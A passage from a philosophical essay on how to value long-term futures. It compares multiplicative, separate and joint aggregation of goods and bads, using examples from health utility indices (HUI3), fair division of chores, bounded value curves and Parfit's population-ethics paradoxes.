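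The constant c also has a concrete meaning, because a score of −c on one dimension makes the whole product zero, whatever the other scores are. A person might be able to defend a choice of that point, but they would also have to claim that no dimension can fall below it. Otherwise, two negative factors can still multiply to a positive value. With c = 3, a future at (−5, −5) gets −2 × −2 = 4, while a much better future at (−2, −2) gets 1 × 1 = 1.

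The constant also moves the zero point. If extinction scores (0, 0), adding 3 to each score gives it a product of 9. Subtracting 9 from every product returns extinction to 0 and gives (−2, 8) a value of 2 and (1, 3) a value of 15. A future at (−2, 5) has a value of −1, which is worse than extinction, even though both factors in its product were positive.

### Health states worse than death

Health economists use this kind of subtraction. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3) is a questionnaire that describes a person's health on eight dimensions: vision, hearing, speech, ambulation, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels. Feeny, Furlong and colleagues (2002), in *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3*, published a function that converts the levels into a single number, based on the preferences of a sample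 of Canadians. Perfect health is 1 and being dead is 0. The formula also appears in a summary for clinicians, the SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025):

u = 1.371 × (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₈) − 0.371

The formula can give values below 0, although the summary describes the index as running from 0, "completely unhealthy", to 1. The scores for the worst levels are 0.61 for vision and for hearing, 0.68 for speech, 0.58 for ambulation, 0.56 for dexterity, 0.46 for emotion, 0.42 for cognition and 0.55 for pain. Their product is 0.0087, which the formula converts to a utility of −0.359 for the worst state, matching the published minimum of −0.36.

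The table starts from perfect health and adds one affliction at a time, each at its worst level. For pain, the worst level is severe pain that prevents most activities, and for emotion it is being so unhappy that life is not worthwhile.

| State of health | Product | Utility | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1 | 1 | – |
| Severe pain | 0.55 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| Severe pain and despair | 0.253 | −0.024 | 0.407 |
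| The same, with the worst vision | 0.154 | −0.159 | 0.135 |
| The same, with the worst hearing | 0.094 | −0.242 | 0.083 |
| All eight dimensions at their worst | 0.0087 | −0.359 | 0.117 |

Since every level score is positive, an improvement on any dimension always raises the utility, and adding a second affliction always lowers it. The utility still falls below zero when the product of the scores is under 0.371/1.371, or about 0.27. A single affliction can't bring the product that low, because the lowest level score is 0.42. On this index, severe pain alone is therefore better than death, but severe pain with despair is slightly worse than death.

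The drawback is that the score can't fall below −0.371 and, as with the multiplier on suffering, each further disaster lowers it by less. Despair lowers a healthy person's score by 0.74, but lowers the score of a person in severe pain by only 0.41. If the losses were added up separately, the eight worst levels would lower a healthy person's score by 4.84, to −3.84.

This makes relief for the worst-off look unimportant. Curing severe pain raises an otherwise healthy person's utility by 0.617, but it raises the utility of a patient at the worst level on the other seven dimensions by only 0.010. According to *The construct validity of the health utilities index mark 3*, a study of lung transplantation, researchers consider an overall change of 0.03 or more clinically important, which is three times this patient's gain.

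One can defend the diminishing loss for some afflictions, since a patient with severe dementia may not miss her eyesight much. This defense is harder to make for pain, but the formula assumes a diminishing loss for every pair of dimensions.

### How survey answers place the zero

A modeller can estimate constants such as 0.371 from people's survey answers. *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (2020) shows how Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues did this when they repeated the exercise in Japan. Like Forethought's scale, their survey relied on gambles, here between the best and worst possible states of health. The researchers fitted a product to the answers, on a scale from the worst state to perfect health, and then rescaled it so that being dead fell at 0.

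The Japanese function is

u = 1.003 × product − 0.003

and its worst state is −0.002. With its own level scores, severe pain with despair comes to 0.18, comfortably better than death. The same description of a person's health is therefore slightly worse than death in one country's index and well above it in the other's. Noto and colleagues think the gap in the minimum probably reflects different attitudes to states worse than death, but say that the question needs more research.

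The position of the zero also hides a disagreement between two groups of respondents. It nearly coincides with the worst state, which represents neither group's view. Of the 774 people in the survey behind the function, 226 thought the worst state was at least as bad as being dead, and on average they placed death 0.315 of the way up from the worst state to perfect health. The other 548 thought death was worse, and on average they placed the worst state 0.113 of the way up from death to perfect health.

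Small coding decisions can change whether a utility is positive or negative. In *Measuring health related quality of life (HRQoL) in community and facility-based care*, Hirdes, Bernier and colleagues (2018) worked out how to estimate HUI3 scores from the routine assessments of Canadian nursing-home residents. Most of their scores match the standard ones, including 0.46 for the worst emotion level. But the assessments don't distinguish the two worst pain levels, so the researchers gave both a score of 0.643. A resident in the worst pain and despair therefore has a utility of +0.03, whereas the original pain score of 0.55 would have given −0.02. Merging the levels is reasonable for describing a population, but it rates some people's health as better than death when the original scores would have rated it as worse.

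These surveys also don't test the product rule where suffering is greatest. Noto and colleagues checked their function against a second group's direct valuations of 53 health states and found fairly good agreement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.742 (1 would be perfect). They drew those states largely from conditions found in the general population. The questionnaire has no level for extreme torment, and ordinary respondents can only guess what it is like.

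### Time spent in a state worse than death

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) multiply the utility of a health state by the time a person spends in it. A year of perfect health is 1 QALY. On the Canadian function, a year of severe pain and despair is −0.024 and a year in the worst state is −0.359. If a patient has five more years of perfect health followed by five in the worst state, her total is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 QALYs, less than the 5 she would have if she died after the good years. The extra time should lower her total here, because time only measures how long a state lasts, while utility measures how good or bad it is.

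The choice of zero doesn't affect how the product within the utility ranks health states, but it matters when the utility is multiplied by time. *Do visual analogue scale (VAS) derived standard gamble (SG) utilities agree with Health Utilities Index utilities?*, a study of rheumatoid arthritis, mentions that researchers can calculate Health Utilities Index (HUI) scores so that 0 is the worst imaginable state. Being dead then has a value of about 0.26, and the ranking of health states stays the same. But if someone multiplied those scores by time without correcting for the new zero, a year of severe pain and despair would count as a gain of about 0.25. Extra years could never lower the total value of a life, however horrible they were.

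The floor limits how much suffering can count for in a QALY calculation. On the Canadian HUI3, about 4.3 months of perfect health are enough to offset a year in the worst state. *Comparison of the HUI3 and the EQ-5D-3L in a nursing home setting* gives a minimum of −0.59 for another questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, with Australian weights, so offsetting a year there would take about seven months. On the Japanese HUI3, less than a day would be enough. These figures come from different countries and different ways of questioning people, so they don't measure one agreed quantity. *Health and happiness research topics*, a forum post on improving such measures, lists how to treat extremely negative states among the questions researchers still have to address.

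### A moved zero for whole futures

The same repair is easy to write down for a future. If P is a product of scores between 0 and 1, and f is how far the worst possible future lies below extinction, then

V = (1 + f) × P − f

This gives 1 when every score is perfect and −f when any score is 0. But it also treats the lack of a good as something bad in itself. Forethought's civilisation with five very high scores and one of 0.03 had a product of 0.021. Using the Canadian value of f, 0.371, that civilisation would be worth −0.34, close to the worst possible future. In the toy model with five uniform scores, about 99% of futures would be worse than extinction, including painless ones that only lacked variety.

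HUI3 avoids this by giving every dimension its own minimum, so that a low score on one dimension cannot ruin a life by itself. A modeller of futures could similarly let diversity run only from 0.6 to 1, while freedom from suffering runs from 0 to 1. A painless but monotonous civilisation with no other faults would then be worth 0.45, and a galaxy of torture chambers would be worth −0.371. This is a considerable improvement because it separates futures that lack something good from futures that contain something terrible.

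But f sets both the lowest possible value and the product below which a future is worse than extinction. On the moral view that puts the worst feasible future at −10,000, the formula becomes V = 10,001 × P − 10,000. A future then needs a product above 0.9999 to be better than extinction, and one with a product of 0.99 would be worth about −99. Someone can believe that the worst futures are vastly worse than extinction and also that many imperfect futures are good, but a shifted product can represent both beliefs only if nearly all of those imperfect futures have products almost exactly equal to 1.

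The diminishing loss is also less plausible for a civilisation than for a patient. A second affliction may matter less to someone whose life the first has already ruined, but a second disaster on another planet strikes people whose lives the first did not ruin. It therefore makes more sense to apply a moved-zero product within each life and then add up across lives and years, as QALY calculations do. The total can then fall without limit as the number of bad lives grows, even though the value of each life has a floor.

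### Sharing out goods and chores

Economists who study fair division face the same difficulty with signs, though they multiply the utilities of different people rather than the scores of different dimensions. A popular way to divide goods among several people is to maximise the product of their utilities, where zero means having no share. A near-zero utility for anyone would make the product small, so the method protects each person from being left with almost nothing.

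For a wide class of preferences, maximising this product gives the same result as a market in which everyone has an equal budget, and the answer is unique and easy to compute. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when some of the items are bads, such as household chores or a firm's debts. ("Manna" is the field's term for whatever is being divided.) The equal-budget market still makes sense, since each chore can have a wage and everyone can be required to earn the same amount, but maximising the product no longer gives the same result.

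One of their examples has two people, here called Ana and Ben, and three chores, here cooking, cleaning and shopping. Ana's disutility is 1 for cooking, 3 for cleaning and 1 for shopping, while Ben's is 2 for cooking and 1 for each of the others. It would be sensible for Ana to cook, Ben to clean, and both to share the shopping equally. Each would then have a utility of −1.5, and the product would be 2.25. Maximising the product would instead have Ana clean and Ben cook and shop, which gives each a utility of −3 and a product of 9. Minimising the product is no better, because it reaches its minimum of 0 when one person does everything and the other does nothing.

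Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore use a different rule for bads. They consider only efficient divisions, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and select those that are critical points of the product of disutilities, such as local maxima and minima. The household has four such divisions, with utilities of (−1, −2), (−1.5, −1.5), (−2, −1) and (−2.5, −0.83). The economists suggest choosing the one with the largest product, here (−1.5, −1.5), but acknowledge that they have no specific ethical argument for this choice.

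If the third item were a treat worth 3 to each of them instead of a chore, Ana and Ben could split it equally and each end up with a utility of 0.5, better than having no share. Maximising the product of utilities would then work as usual, even though cooking and cleaning would still be bads. This depends on whether some division leaves everyone who could benefit from a share better off than having none, without hurting anyone who could not. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes the two cases as goods overwhelming bads and bads overwhelming goods. With a treat worth exactly 2, both would end up at 0. The equal-budget market never makes one person better off than having no share while making another worse off.

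*Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) also reports that the number of market solutions can grow exponentially when bads dominate. One example with six people and five chores has 31 solutions. With at least four people and two bads, any rule that always picks a single efficient division in which nobody envies anyone else, including any rule for choosing among the market solutions, will sometimes change people's utilities abruptly when preferences change slightly.

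Reducing the total burden can hurt someone. When people with additive utilities share goods, the market rule ensures that extra goods never make anyone worse off. For two or more bads, Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no efficient rule with a single answer can ensure both that a reduction in the bads never makes anyone worse off and that nobody does worse than with an equal share of every chore. Suppose Ana's disutility is 1 for doing all the cooking and 4 for all the cleaning, while Ben's is 4 for the cooking and 1 for the cleaning. Ana cooks, Ben cleans, and each has a utility of −1. If the amount of cooking falls to a ninth of what it was, an equal share of both chores would give Ben −13/18, so the rule must give him at least that. At least 5/18 of the cleaning must then go to Ana, and her utility falls from −1 to −10/9 or lower.

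## Adding up goods and bads separately or together

Adding up goods and bads avoids the problem with negative factors, because a total can fall below zero without turning later improvements into losses. But if value is proportional to the net total, the size of a future matters more than almost anything else about it. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise.

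Humanity could in principle affect about 10²² stars. If value is proportional to the number of flourishing star systems, the utopia is worth about 10⁻²² and the gamble about 10⁻⁵, so the gamble is better by a factor of roughly 10¹⁷. (The 0.0001 that Moorhouse and MacAskill give this utopia in their illustrative numbers would reverse the verdict, so it must stand in for something much smaller.)

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of something enormous above a certainty of something excellent. A person could accept this ranking and still refuse the gamble because, as Forethought points out, a theory of what is better can be combined with a rule against taking fanatical gambles. But many people would deny that the gamble is better, and they can if they hold a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit. If that limit is 1 and a guaranteed utopia gets halfway there,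 the utopia is worth 0.5, while a 0.001% chance of even a perfect future is worth at most 0.00001.

### Two orders of operation

A bounded view needs a curve that flattens as the amounts grow. A convenient one is

f(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

It reaches 0.5 at one unit of good and 0.9 at nine, and it approaches 1 without getting there. For bads it is the mirror image and approaches −1. (Whether suffering should have a floor is disputed, but the mirror image keeps the arithmetic simple.)

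Let g be the total of goods and b the total of bads, with an exchange rate of k = 1. Separate aggregation puts each total through the curve and then adds the results:

V = f(g) + f(−b)

Joint aggregation subtracts first and uses the curve once:

V = f(g − b)

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse [finm], 2025), the forum summary of the essay, gives the separate rule as f(g) + h(b), so goods (g) and bads (b) can follow different curves.

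Forethought compares a mixed future, with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, to a pure one, with 5 units of good and no bad. Under joint aggregation, the mixed future is better, with a value of f(9) = 0.90 compared with f(5) = 0.83 for the pure one. Under separate aggregation, the mixed future is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, about half as much as the pure one. The unit of bad lowers the mixed future's value by only 0.009 in the joint calculation, because the curve is already nearly flat at that total, but by 0.5 in the separate calculation, because bads have their own curve, which is steep at the start.

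Whether the two rules disagree depends on where f reaches its halfway point. If that point were 5 units instead of 1, the two futures would tie at 0.5 each under separate aggregation. If it were any higher, both rules would favour the mixed future.

| Future | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 5 good, no bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100 good, 10 bad | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 good, 100 bad | 0.999 | 0.009 |
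| 100 good, 100 bad | 0 | 0 |
| 101 good, 100 bad | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

With this curve, the separate rule simplifies to

V = 1/(1 + b) − 1/(1 + g)

which is positive exactly when goods exceed bads. The two rules therefore agree about which futures are better than extinction, although they wouldn't if bads followed a steeper curve than goods. They disagree about how much better. Once g is very large, the separate value is close to 1/(1 + b), which depends only on the suffering. That is why the flourishing civilisation with 100 units of good and 10 of suffering comes out near the top of the scale on the joint rule and barely above extinction on the separate one.

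The gap widens as the civilisation grows. If it becomes ten times larger with the same ten-to-one mix of good and suffering, its separate value drops from 0.08 to 0.009, much as it did under the multiplier on the amount of suffering. For this mix, the separate value is highest, at 0.52, with about 3.2 units of good and 0.32 of suffering.

Forethought regards separate aggregation as the more natural of the two. One reason to agree is that the joint rule gives suffering little weight wherever there is plenty of happiness. In a world with 100 units of good and no bads, the first unit of suffering lowers the world's value by 0.0001 under the joint rule. Under the separate rule it lowers the value by 0.5, however happy everyone else is. But the separate rule gives additional suffering little weight wherever there is already plenty of it, because the second unit lowers the value by 0.17 and the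 tenth by only 0.009. Under both rules, the weight of a victim's pain depends on what else is in the world, which is not true of plain subtraction.

### One star system among 10²²

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a bounded view does not make a near-best future easy to reach if goods and bads are added up separately. If a single happy solar system gets most of the way to the upper limit on the value of goods, a civilisation has many ways to get there and can waste most of its resources without losing much of that value. But the disvalue of bads follows a separate curve, so being close to the limit on goods does not guarantee that the future is close to the best overall.

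They suppose that the common-sense utopia, around one star, gets at least halfway to the upper limit. If goods and bads follow the same curve, one star system's worth of suffering gets at least halfway to the lower limit. Suppose a civilisation has spread to all 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bads. Its goods are worth almost exactly 1, but its bads add up to one star system's worth and subtract at least 0.5. The total is at most just under 0.5, so the future is not mostly great. If the utopia is worth 0.8, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative numbers, the same amount of suffering leaves only 0.2.

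To give an idea of the proportion, a footnote in Forethought's essay compares it with the world's wealth of about $400 trillion. One part in 10²² of that is four millionths of a cent. (The footnote says less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which looks like a slip for a dollar.)

The argument assumes that goods and bads are symmetric, that the limit is low enough for one star system to get halfway to it, and that the limit applies to the difference humanity makes, not to the value of the whole universe. Exact symmetry matters least of these. If the curve for bads is steeper or goes lower, as Moorhouse and MacAskill find plausible, the argument needs even less suffering. Asymmetry could rescue an easygoing view only if it went the other way, for instance with a floor of −0.4 on bads. No amount of torment could then bring a universe full of happiness below 0.6, so a future with far more torment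 than joy could still be mostly great if it had vast amounts of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill call asymmetry in this direction entirely implausible.

The number results from the low limit. Let H be the number of star systems at which the curve reaches halfway to 1, so that f(x) = x/(H + |x|). The table shows the values as H rises, each as a fraction of the value of a universe filled with flourishing.

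| Star systems needed to get halfway (H) | Value of a one-star utopia | Share of bads at which a full universe stops being mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10⁻²² |
| 5 × 10¹¹ (about a galaxy) | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |
| 10²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 23% |
| No limit | 10⁻²² | 25% |

As long as H is small compared with the universe, about H star systems' worth of suffering is enough to spoil a full universe. Raising the limit increases the amount of suffering needed, but the one-star utopia then loses nearly all its value, and the fanatical gamble comes out ahead again. Forethought likewise argues that with a higher limit, the view ends up fussy for the same reasons as linear views and no longer fits the intuitions about the common-sense utopia that motivated a limit. The third assumption matters because a limit on the value of the whole universe acts, in practice, like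 the bottom row of the table.

The argument also relies on a forecast, because the 10²² calculation shows fussiness only if nearly all likely futures contain at least a star system's worth of suffering. A civilisation of that size seems very likely to contain that much suffering unless people make great efforts to prevent it.

The best feasible future might well contain suffering too. This would make it easier for a future to count as mostly great, since it needs only half the value of the best feasible one. If the best feasible future had three star systems of suffering, its value before rescaling would be 1/4, and futures with fewer than seven would count as mostly great. But this is only slightly more lenient. On this curve, a vast future is mostly great only if its suffering is less than about twice that of the best feasible future (plus one star system), and the amount of suffering in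 likely futures could easily vary by many orders of magnitude.

### Scale tipping

Joint aggregation doesn't give small amounts of suffering this much weight. If 51% of the 10²² star systems were flourishing and 49% were full of misery, the flourishing systems would outnumber the miserable ones by 2 × 10²⁰, and the future's value would be within 10⁻²⁰ of the upper limit. Nearly every large future is therefore close to the top or bottom of the scale, so the view is easygoing if goods are likely to outweigh bads.

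Moorhouse and MacAskill object to how the joint rule treats cases between the two extremes. Suppose a million galaxies of bads are exactly offset by galaxies of goods, so that this future is as good as extinction. Now add one common-sense utopia around a single star. If that utopia would be mostly great in an otherwise empty universe, the joint rule implies that the whole future is now mostly great too. They call this "scale tipping" and find it strange that such a small change in the balance could make such a large difference.

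A million galaxies contain about 5 × 10¹⁷ star systems. If the exchange rate were 1 + 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ instead of exactly 1, the utopia's contribution would disappear and the future would again be as good as extinction. Nobody's moral judgment about happiness and suffering is that precise, so someone who knew everything about such a future might still have no idea whether it was excellent or terrible.

A defender of joint aggregation can reply that the jump is no odder than what a bounded view with a low limit already implies, which is that one happy star system can turn an empty universe into a mostly great one. If galaxies with perfectly balanced joy and torment are as good as nothing, adding a utopia to them should be as good as adding it to nothing. The reply is consistent, but it relies on the premise that vast torment can be as good as nothing if there is enough joy elsewhere. A linear view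 at k = 1 shares that premise, but there the extra star system raises the future's value by only 10⁻²².

The verdict is harder to accept when it is stated as a gamble. If the utopia is worth 0.6, the joint rule implies that a million galaxies of torment, a million galaxies of joy and one utopia are together better than a 59% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. The best feasible future might contain no torment. The 49% example is similar, and it doesn't depend on an exact balance, so it seems to me a worse problem for joint aggregation than tipping. The rule avoids fussiness by ignoring almost any amount of misery in a large enough civilisation, as long as there is slightly more happiness.

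### Moments, lives or galaxies

Separate aggregation faces a difficulty that joint aggregation does not, because it is hard to say whether to aggregate moments, whole lives, galaxies or something else. A reader posting as OscarD raised this objection in a footnote to a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary, and found the separate rule "quite implausible" partly for this reason. OscarD's main comment proposed a different rule, based on average welfare and numbers, which also avoids scale tipping. MacAskill replied to the proposal but not to the footnote.

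The objection is a serious one, because the choice can change the result completely. Take a life with 10 units of good and 9 of bad. Counted as a whole, it is a good life with a net score of 1, so it adds one unit to the goods and nothing to the bads:

V = f(1) = 0.5

Counted by moments, its good moments go into one total and its bad moments into the other:

V = f(10) + f(−9) = 0.909 − 0.900 ≈ 0.01

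A thousand such lives are worth 0.999 by the first calculation and about 0.00001 by the second, even though the people's experiences are the same in both.

The one-in-10²² argument also depends on which unit we count by. If we count by star systems, and one of them is full of misery, that system is a bad and the future isn't mostly great. If we count by galaxies, the miserable system belongs to a galaxy that is overwhelmingly happy, so the future contains only goods and its value is almost 1. Or suppose the same amount of suffering is spread thinly, as toothaches and disappointments in lives that are otherwise wonderful. Then there are no bads if we count by lives, but a star system's worth if we count by moments. Moorhouse and MacAskill's result therefore holds only for units fine enough that the suffering isn't counted as part of something larger and happy overall.

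If we count the whole future as a single unit, separate aggregation becomes joint aggregation, because we subtract all the bads within that unit before applying the curve to what is left. The two rules are the ends of a range, with counting by lives and by galaxies in between. The joint rule gives the same answer however we divide up the future, because the order of subtraction doesn't matter.

A defender of separate aggregation could argue for subtracting bads from goods within each life but not between lives. Someone who has a painful operation and then enjoys years of good health is herself compensated for the pain, whereas a caged animal gets nothing from its owners' happiness. But on this view, a life that includes a month of torture would count as purely good if the rest was pleasant enough. It is also unclear how to count the very short-lived digital beings that Forethought mentions,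 which people might run for one task and then shut down. A thousand runs of the same program could be one life with some bad hours or a thousand lives, a few of them entirely bad.

A hedonist, who thinks that only conscious experiences matter, might prefer moments as the unit. But a moment can last a second or a minute, and a minute can contain both pleasure and pain. This vagueness doesn't matter in a linear theory, because every way of dividing up experience gives the same total. Someone who aggregates goods and bads separately would have to defend a particular unit, and no one in the forum exchange proposes one.

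### The rest of the universe

All these calculations apply the limit to what humanity does. It would be more natural to evaluate the universe as a whole, including any aliens, but then the limit makes almost no difference. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, and in a large and populated universe, even the whole of human history may cover only a short stretch of the curve.

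Tarsney and Thomas (2020) studied a closely related effect in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They call a theory additive if the value of a world is a sum of separate contributions from each individual. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, is not additive. In their example, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and the world can be improved either by raising them all to 2 or by creating new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, raising everyone to 2 gives the higher average, no matter how many new people could be created.

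That changes when there is a large background population, meaning individuals who exist whatever we choose. On a cautious estimate in the paper's later version, 10¹¹ mammals were alive at any given time since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and a tenth of them died and were replaced each year, which makes about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. If their welfare averaged exactly zero, raising the ten billion people to 2 gives the world an average of 3 × 10⁻⁸, while creating a hundred billion new people gives it 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, eight times as high.

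Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level view whose threshold is the background's average welfare. This happens because each new person changes the average so little that the effect of adding several people is close to the sum of their separate effects. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views on which extra lives have diminishing value and for many egalitarian views. Their theorems don't directly cover a bounded curve applied to a total, but a short enough stretch of such a curve is nearly straight, so changes along it nearly add up too. Their estimates help to show how short humanity's stretch may be.

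The later version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* estimates that the universe is at least 154 times the size of the part we could ever reach. More than 99% of any life elsewhere is therefore probably out of reach. Suppose the other 153 regions are as full of flourishing as humanity could make its own. If humanity then fills half its region instead of all of it, it achieves 50.2% of the value it could have added, which is almost exactly proportional, however low the limit on value. A 0.001% chance of filling the region is again about 10¹⁷ times better than a guaranteed utopia around one star, so the limit does not prevent the fanatical choice it was meant to prevent.

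Under separate aggregation, goods and bads on Earth each fall on a straight stretch of their own curve, with a slope that depends on how much good or bad exists elsewhere. With the curve used here, offsetting one unit of suffering on Earth takes about 100 units of good if the rest of the universe contains ten times as much good as bad, but only about 0.01 units if it contains ten times as much bad as good. Like the general multiplier, this rule makes the importance of suffering here depend on places we can never reach. Joint aggregation doesn't have this problem, because goods and bads move along the same curve.

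This depends on there being a great deal of life elsewhere, and Tarsney and Thomas take no position on whether there is. They are confident only that the background population is much larger than the present human population, since past animals on Earth alone outnumber present humans by a wide margin. If the universe is otherwise empty, a limit on total value could still affect choices about humanity's long-term future.

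### Limiting only the difference humanity makes

One can keep the limit effective in a crowded universe by leaving out whatever humanity doesn't affect. In one version, called a causal domain restriction, each agent evaluates only what could happen in her own causal future. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* objects that this gives up the attractive idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. It is hard to explain why improving one's own region should count in favour of an act that makes the world worse.

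The paper also shows that two agents with the same values and the same information can work against each other. Its example uses average utilitarianism, but separate aggregation causes similar clashes. Suppose 9 units of suffering will occur during the next century whatever anyone does, and that people can then choose either 10 units of good with 1 of bad, or 5 of good with none. People today count the coming suffering, so the options are worth 0 and −0.07 to them, and they favour the first. People a century from now no longer count it, so the options are worth 0.41 and 0.83 to them, and they favour the second. People today would therefore have a reason to restrict their successors' choices, though neither generation has made a mistake by its own standards.

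Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a version that looks at the difference humanity makes, which is the value of the universe with humanity's actions minus its value without them. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine the same idea for individuals in *On the desire to make a difference*. In one of their examples, Jon hears of a landslide and can join the rescue. If the disaster is severe, he will save 6 people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save 2 and 1 will die. Someone who cared only about making the biggest difference would hope for the severe disaster, and that is not a benevolent hope.

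Jon can't choose how severe the landslide is, so his preference does no harm. With uncertainty, however, a limit on the difference one makes can lead to choices that are worse for the world. Such a limit violates stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of a world at least that good, and for some level it gives a higher chance. It seems clear that someone who cares only about how good the world is should never choose a dominated option.

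Suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens in a distant region have produced 10 units of good, and a 50% chance that there are no aliens. A steady plan adds 5 units in either case. A risky plan adds 16 units if there are no aliens and nothing if there are.

| Plan | World's total if no aliens | World's total if aliens | Average value of humanity's difference, using f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 15 | 0.83 |
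| Risky | 16 | 10 | 0.47 |

The risky plan guarantees that the world will contain at least 10 units of good, while the steady plan gives only an even chance of that. Both plans give an even chance of at least 15, and only the risky plan can reach 16, so the risky plan dominates. Yet on a bounded difference-making view the steady plan is better, by 0.83 to 0.47, because adding 16 units counts for little more than adding 5.

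Focusing on differences causes this problem only when the curve is bent. Greaves and colleagues note that an agent who maximises the expected difference avoids it. Here, that agent would choose the risky plan, with an average of 8 units against 5. But with a straight curve, the agent would again accept the fanatical gamble.

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making preferences can't be expressions of pure benevolence. They don't call these preferences immoral, and they leave open whether other considerations could justify them. For example, an individual might reasonably want a meaningful life as well as a better world. That justification is less help to someone who proposes a bounded difference-making view as an account of how good futures are.

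They also warn that the problem gets worse when many agents share such preferences. Suppose a thousand civilisations each choose between adding 5 units for certain and taking an independent gamble with a 50% chance of adding 16 and a 50% chance of adding nothing. If each applies the curve only to the difference it makes itself, each will take the 5 units, and the total will be 5,000. If they had all gambled, the successes and failures would have largely evened out, and the total would almost certainly have been above 7,000.

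## Whether the badness of suffering has a limit

A curve such as x/(1 + |x|) limits how bad suffering can be as well as how good happiness and other goods can be. The limit on goods has some appeal, because a person can reasonably think that the trillionth happy life adds less value to the world than the first did. Few people would think that the trillionth life of agony makes the world worse by less than the first did.

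In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared two imagined hells. In Hell One, the last ten people in history each suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, the last ten million people each suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. Judged by average welfare alone, Hell Two is better, because each person suffers for one day less. But Hell Two contains nearly a million times as much suffering, and Parfit thought it was worse. He found it very implausible that extra suffering stops mattering once the total is large enough.

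Each extra life can add less value than the one before without the total having a limit. If successive lives are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. If they are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total stays below 2 however many lives are added. Parfit rejected both patterns for suffering, holding that one more life of agony is always just as bad, however many others there are.

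### The Absurd Conclusion

Parfit took seriously the idea that the value of extra happy lives has a limit, because such a limit blocks what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. If the value of extra lives is limited, the larger population can't be better just because it has more people. Parfit therefore considered a theory that limits how much value extra good lives can add within any one period, such as a century, but doesn't limit the badness of suffering.

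Suppose the value of happiness has a limit but the badness of suffering does not. Then a large enough population whose lives are far better than ours, though each includes some intense suffering, would be worse than ten billion people with today's quality of life. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. It follows because extra happiness adds nothing once the limit is reached, while every bout of suffering still subtracts. Parfit avoided it by aggregating over whole lives rather than moments, so that an extra person whose life is well worth living doesn't make the outcome worse by having some painful months. Among extra people, only those whose lives are not worth living subtract value.

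A harder case involves only a few bad lives. Suppose nearly everyone flourishes, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that brings constant suffering and makes life not worth living. Suppose also that ten billion good lives have a value of 100, which is the ceiling for any century, and that each wretched life has a value of −1. Now suppose there are N groups of ten billion people, each including one such wretched person.

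- If the groups live one after another, a century each, every century is worth 100 − 1 = 99, and the whole is worth 99N.
- If the groups all live in the same century, spread over many planets, their good lives together only reach the ceiling, and the whole is worth 100 − N.

With a thousand groups, the totals are 99,000 and −900. The two futures contain the same lives, with the same happiness and misery, yet one is very good and the other is worse than if nobody had lived. This is the Absurd Conclusion. Different figures would only change the number of groups needed to reach it. If a wretched life were worth −0.000001, the crowded century would turn bad after a hundred million groups instead of a hundred.

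Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, consider whether the absurdity lies in treating time differently from space. ("Theory X" was Parfit's name for the population theory he was looking for, which would avoid this conclusion and several others.) If so, a single ceiling for the whole of history would remove it. Both futures would be worth 100 − N, and it wouldn't matter when people lived. But the value would still change from positive to negative as the population grew. It could be good that there is life on Earth and bad that there is life on many other planets, even if nobody on those planets is worse off than people here. Beard and Kaczmarek call this Another Absurd Conclusion and find it just as absurd. The mixed rule with a multiplier on the amount of suffering also changes the flourishing civilisation's value from positive to negative when it grows tenfold.

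Parfit avoided this problem by removing the limit on the value of goods. On what he later called the Simple View, any life worth living is good in itself, and further such lives don't diminish in value. The N groups are then worth 99N however they are arranged in time.

This brings the Repugnant Conclusion back, so Parfit needed another way to block it. One option was a "Valueless Level", a quality of life below which people's lives may be worth living for them but do not make the outcome better. As Parfit admitted, this leads to a milder version of the same problem. A vast future of people just below that level, with one wretched life in every ten billion, would be worse than no future people at all. The problem seems to arise whenever some large class of decent lives stops adding value while wretched lives still subtract it. His alternative, the Lexical View, lets every life worth living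 add some value but holds that no number of mediocre lives could be as valuable as a single blissful one.

### Theories that give later lives less weight

Other philosophers have kept the idea that additional good lives add less and less value. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, grouped such theories as Diminishing Value Views. These views differ considerably in how they treat bad lives.

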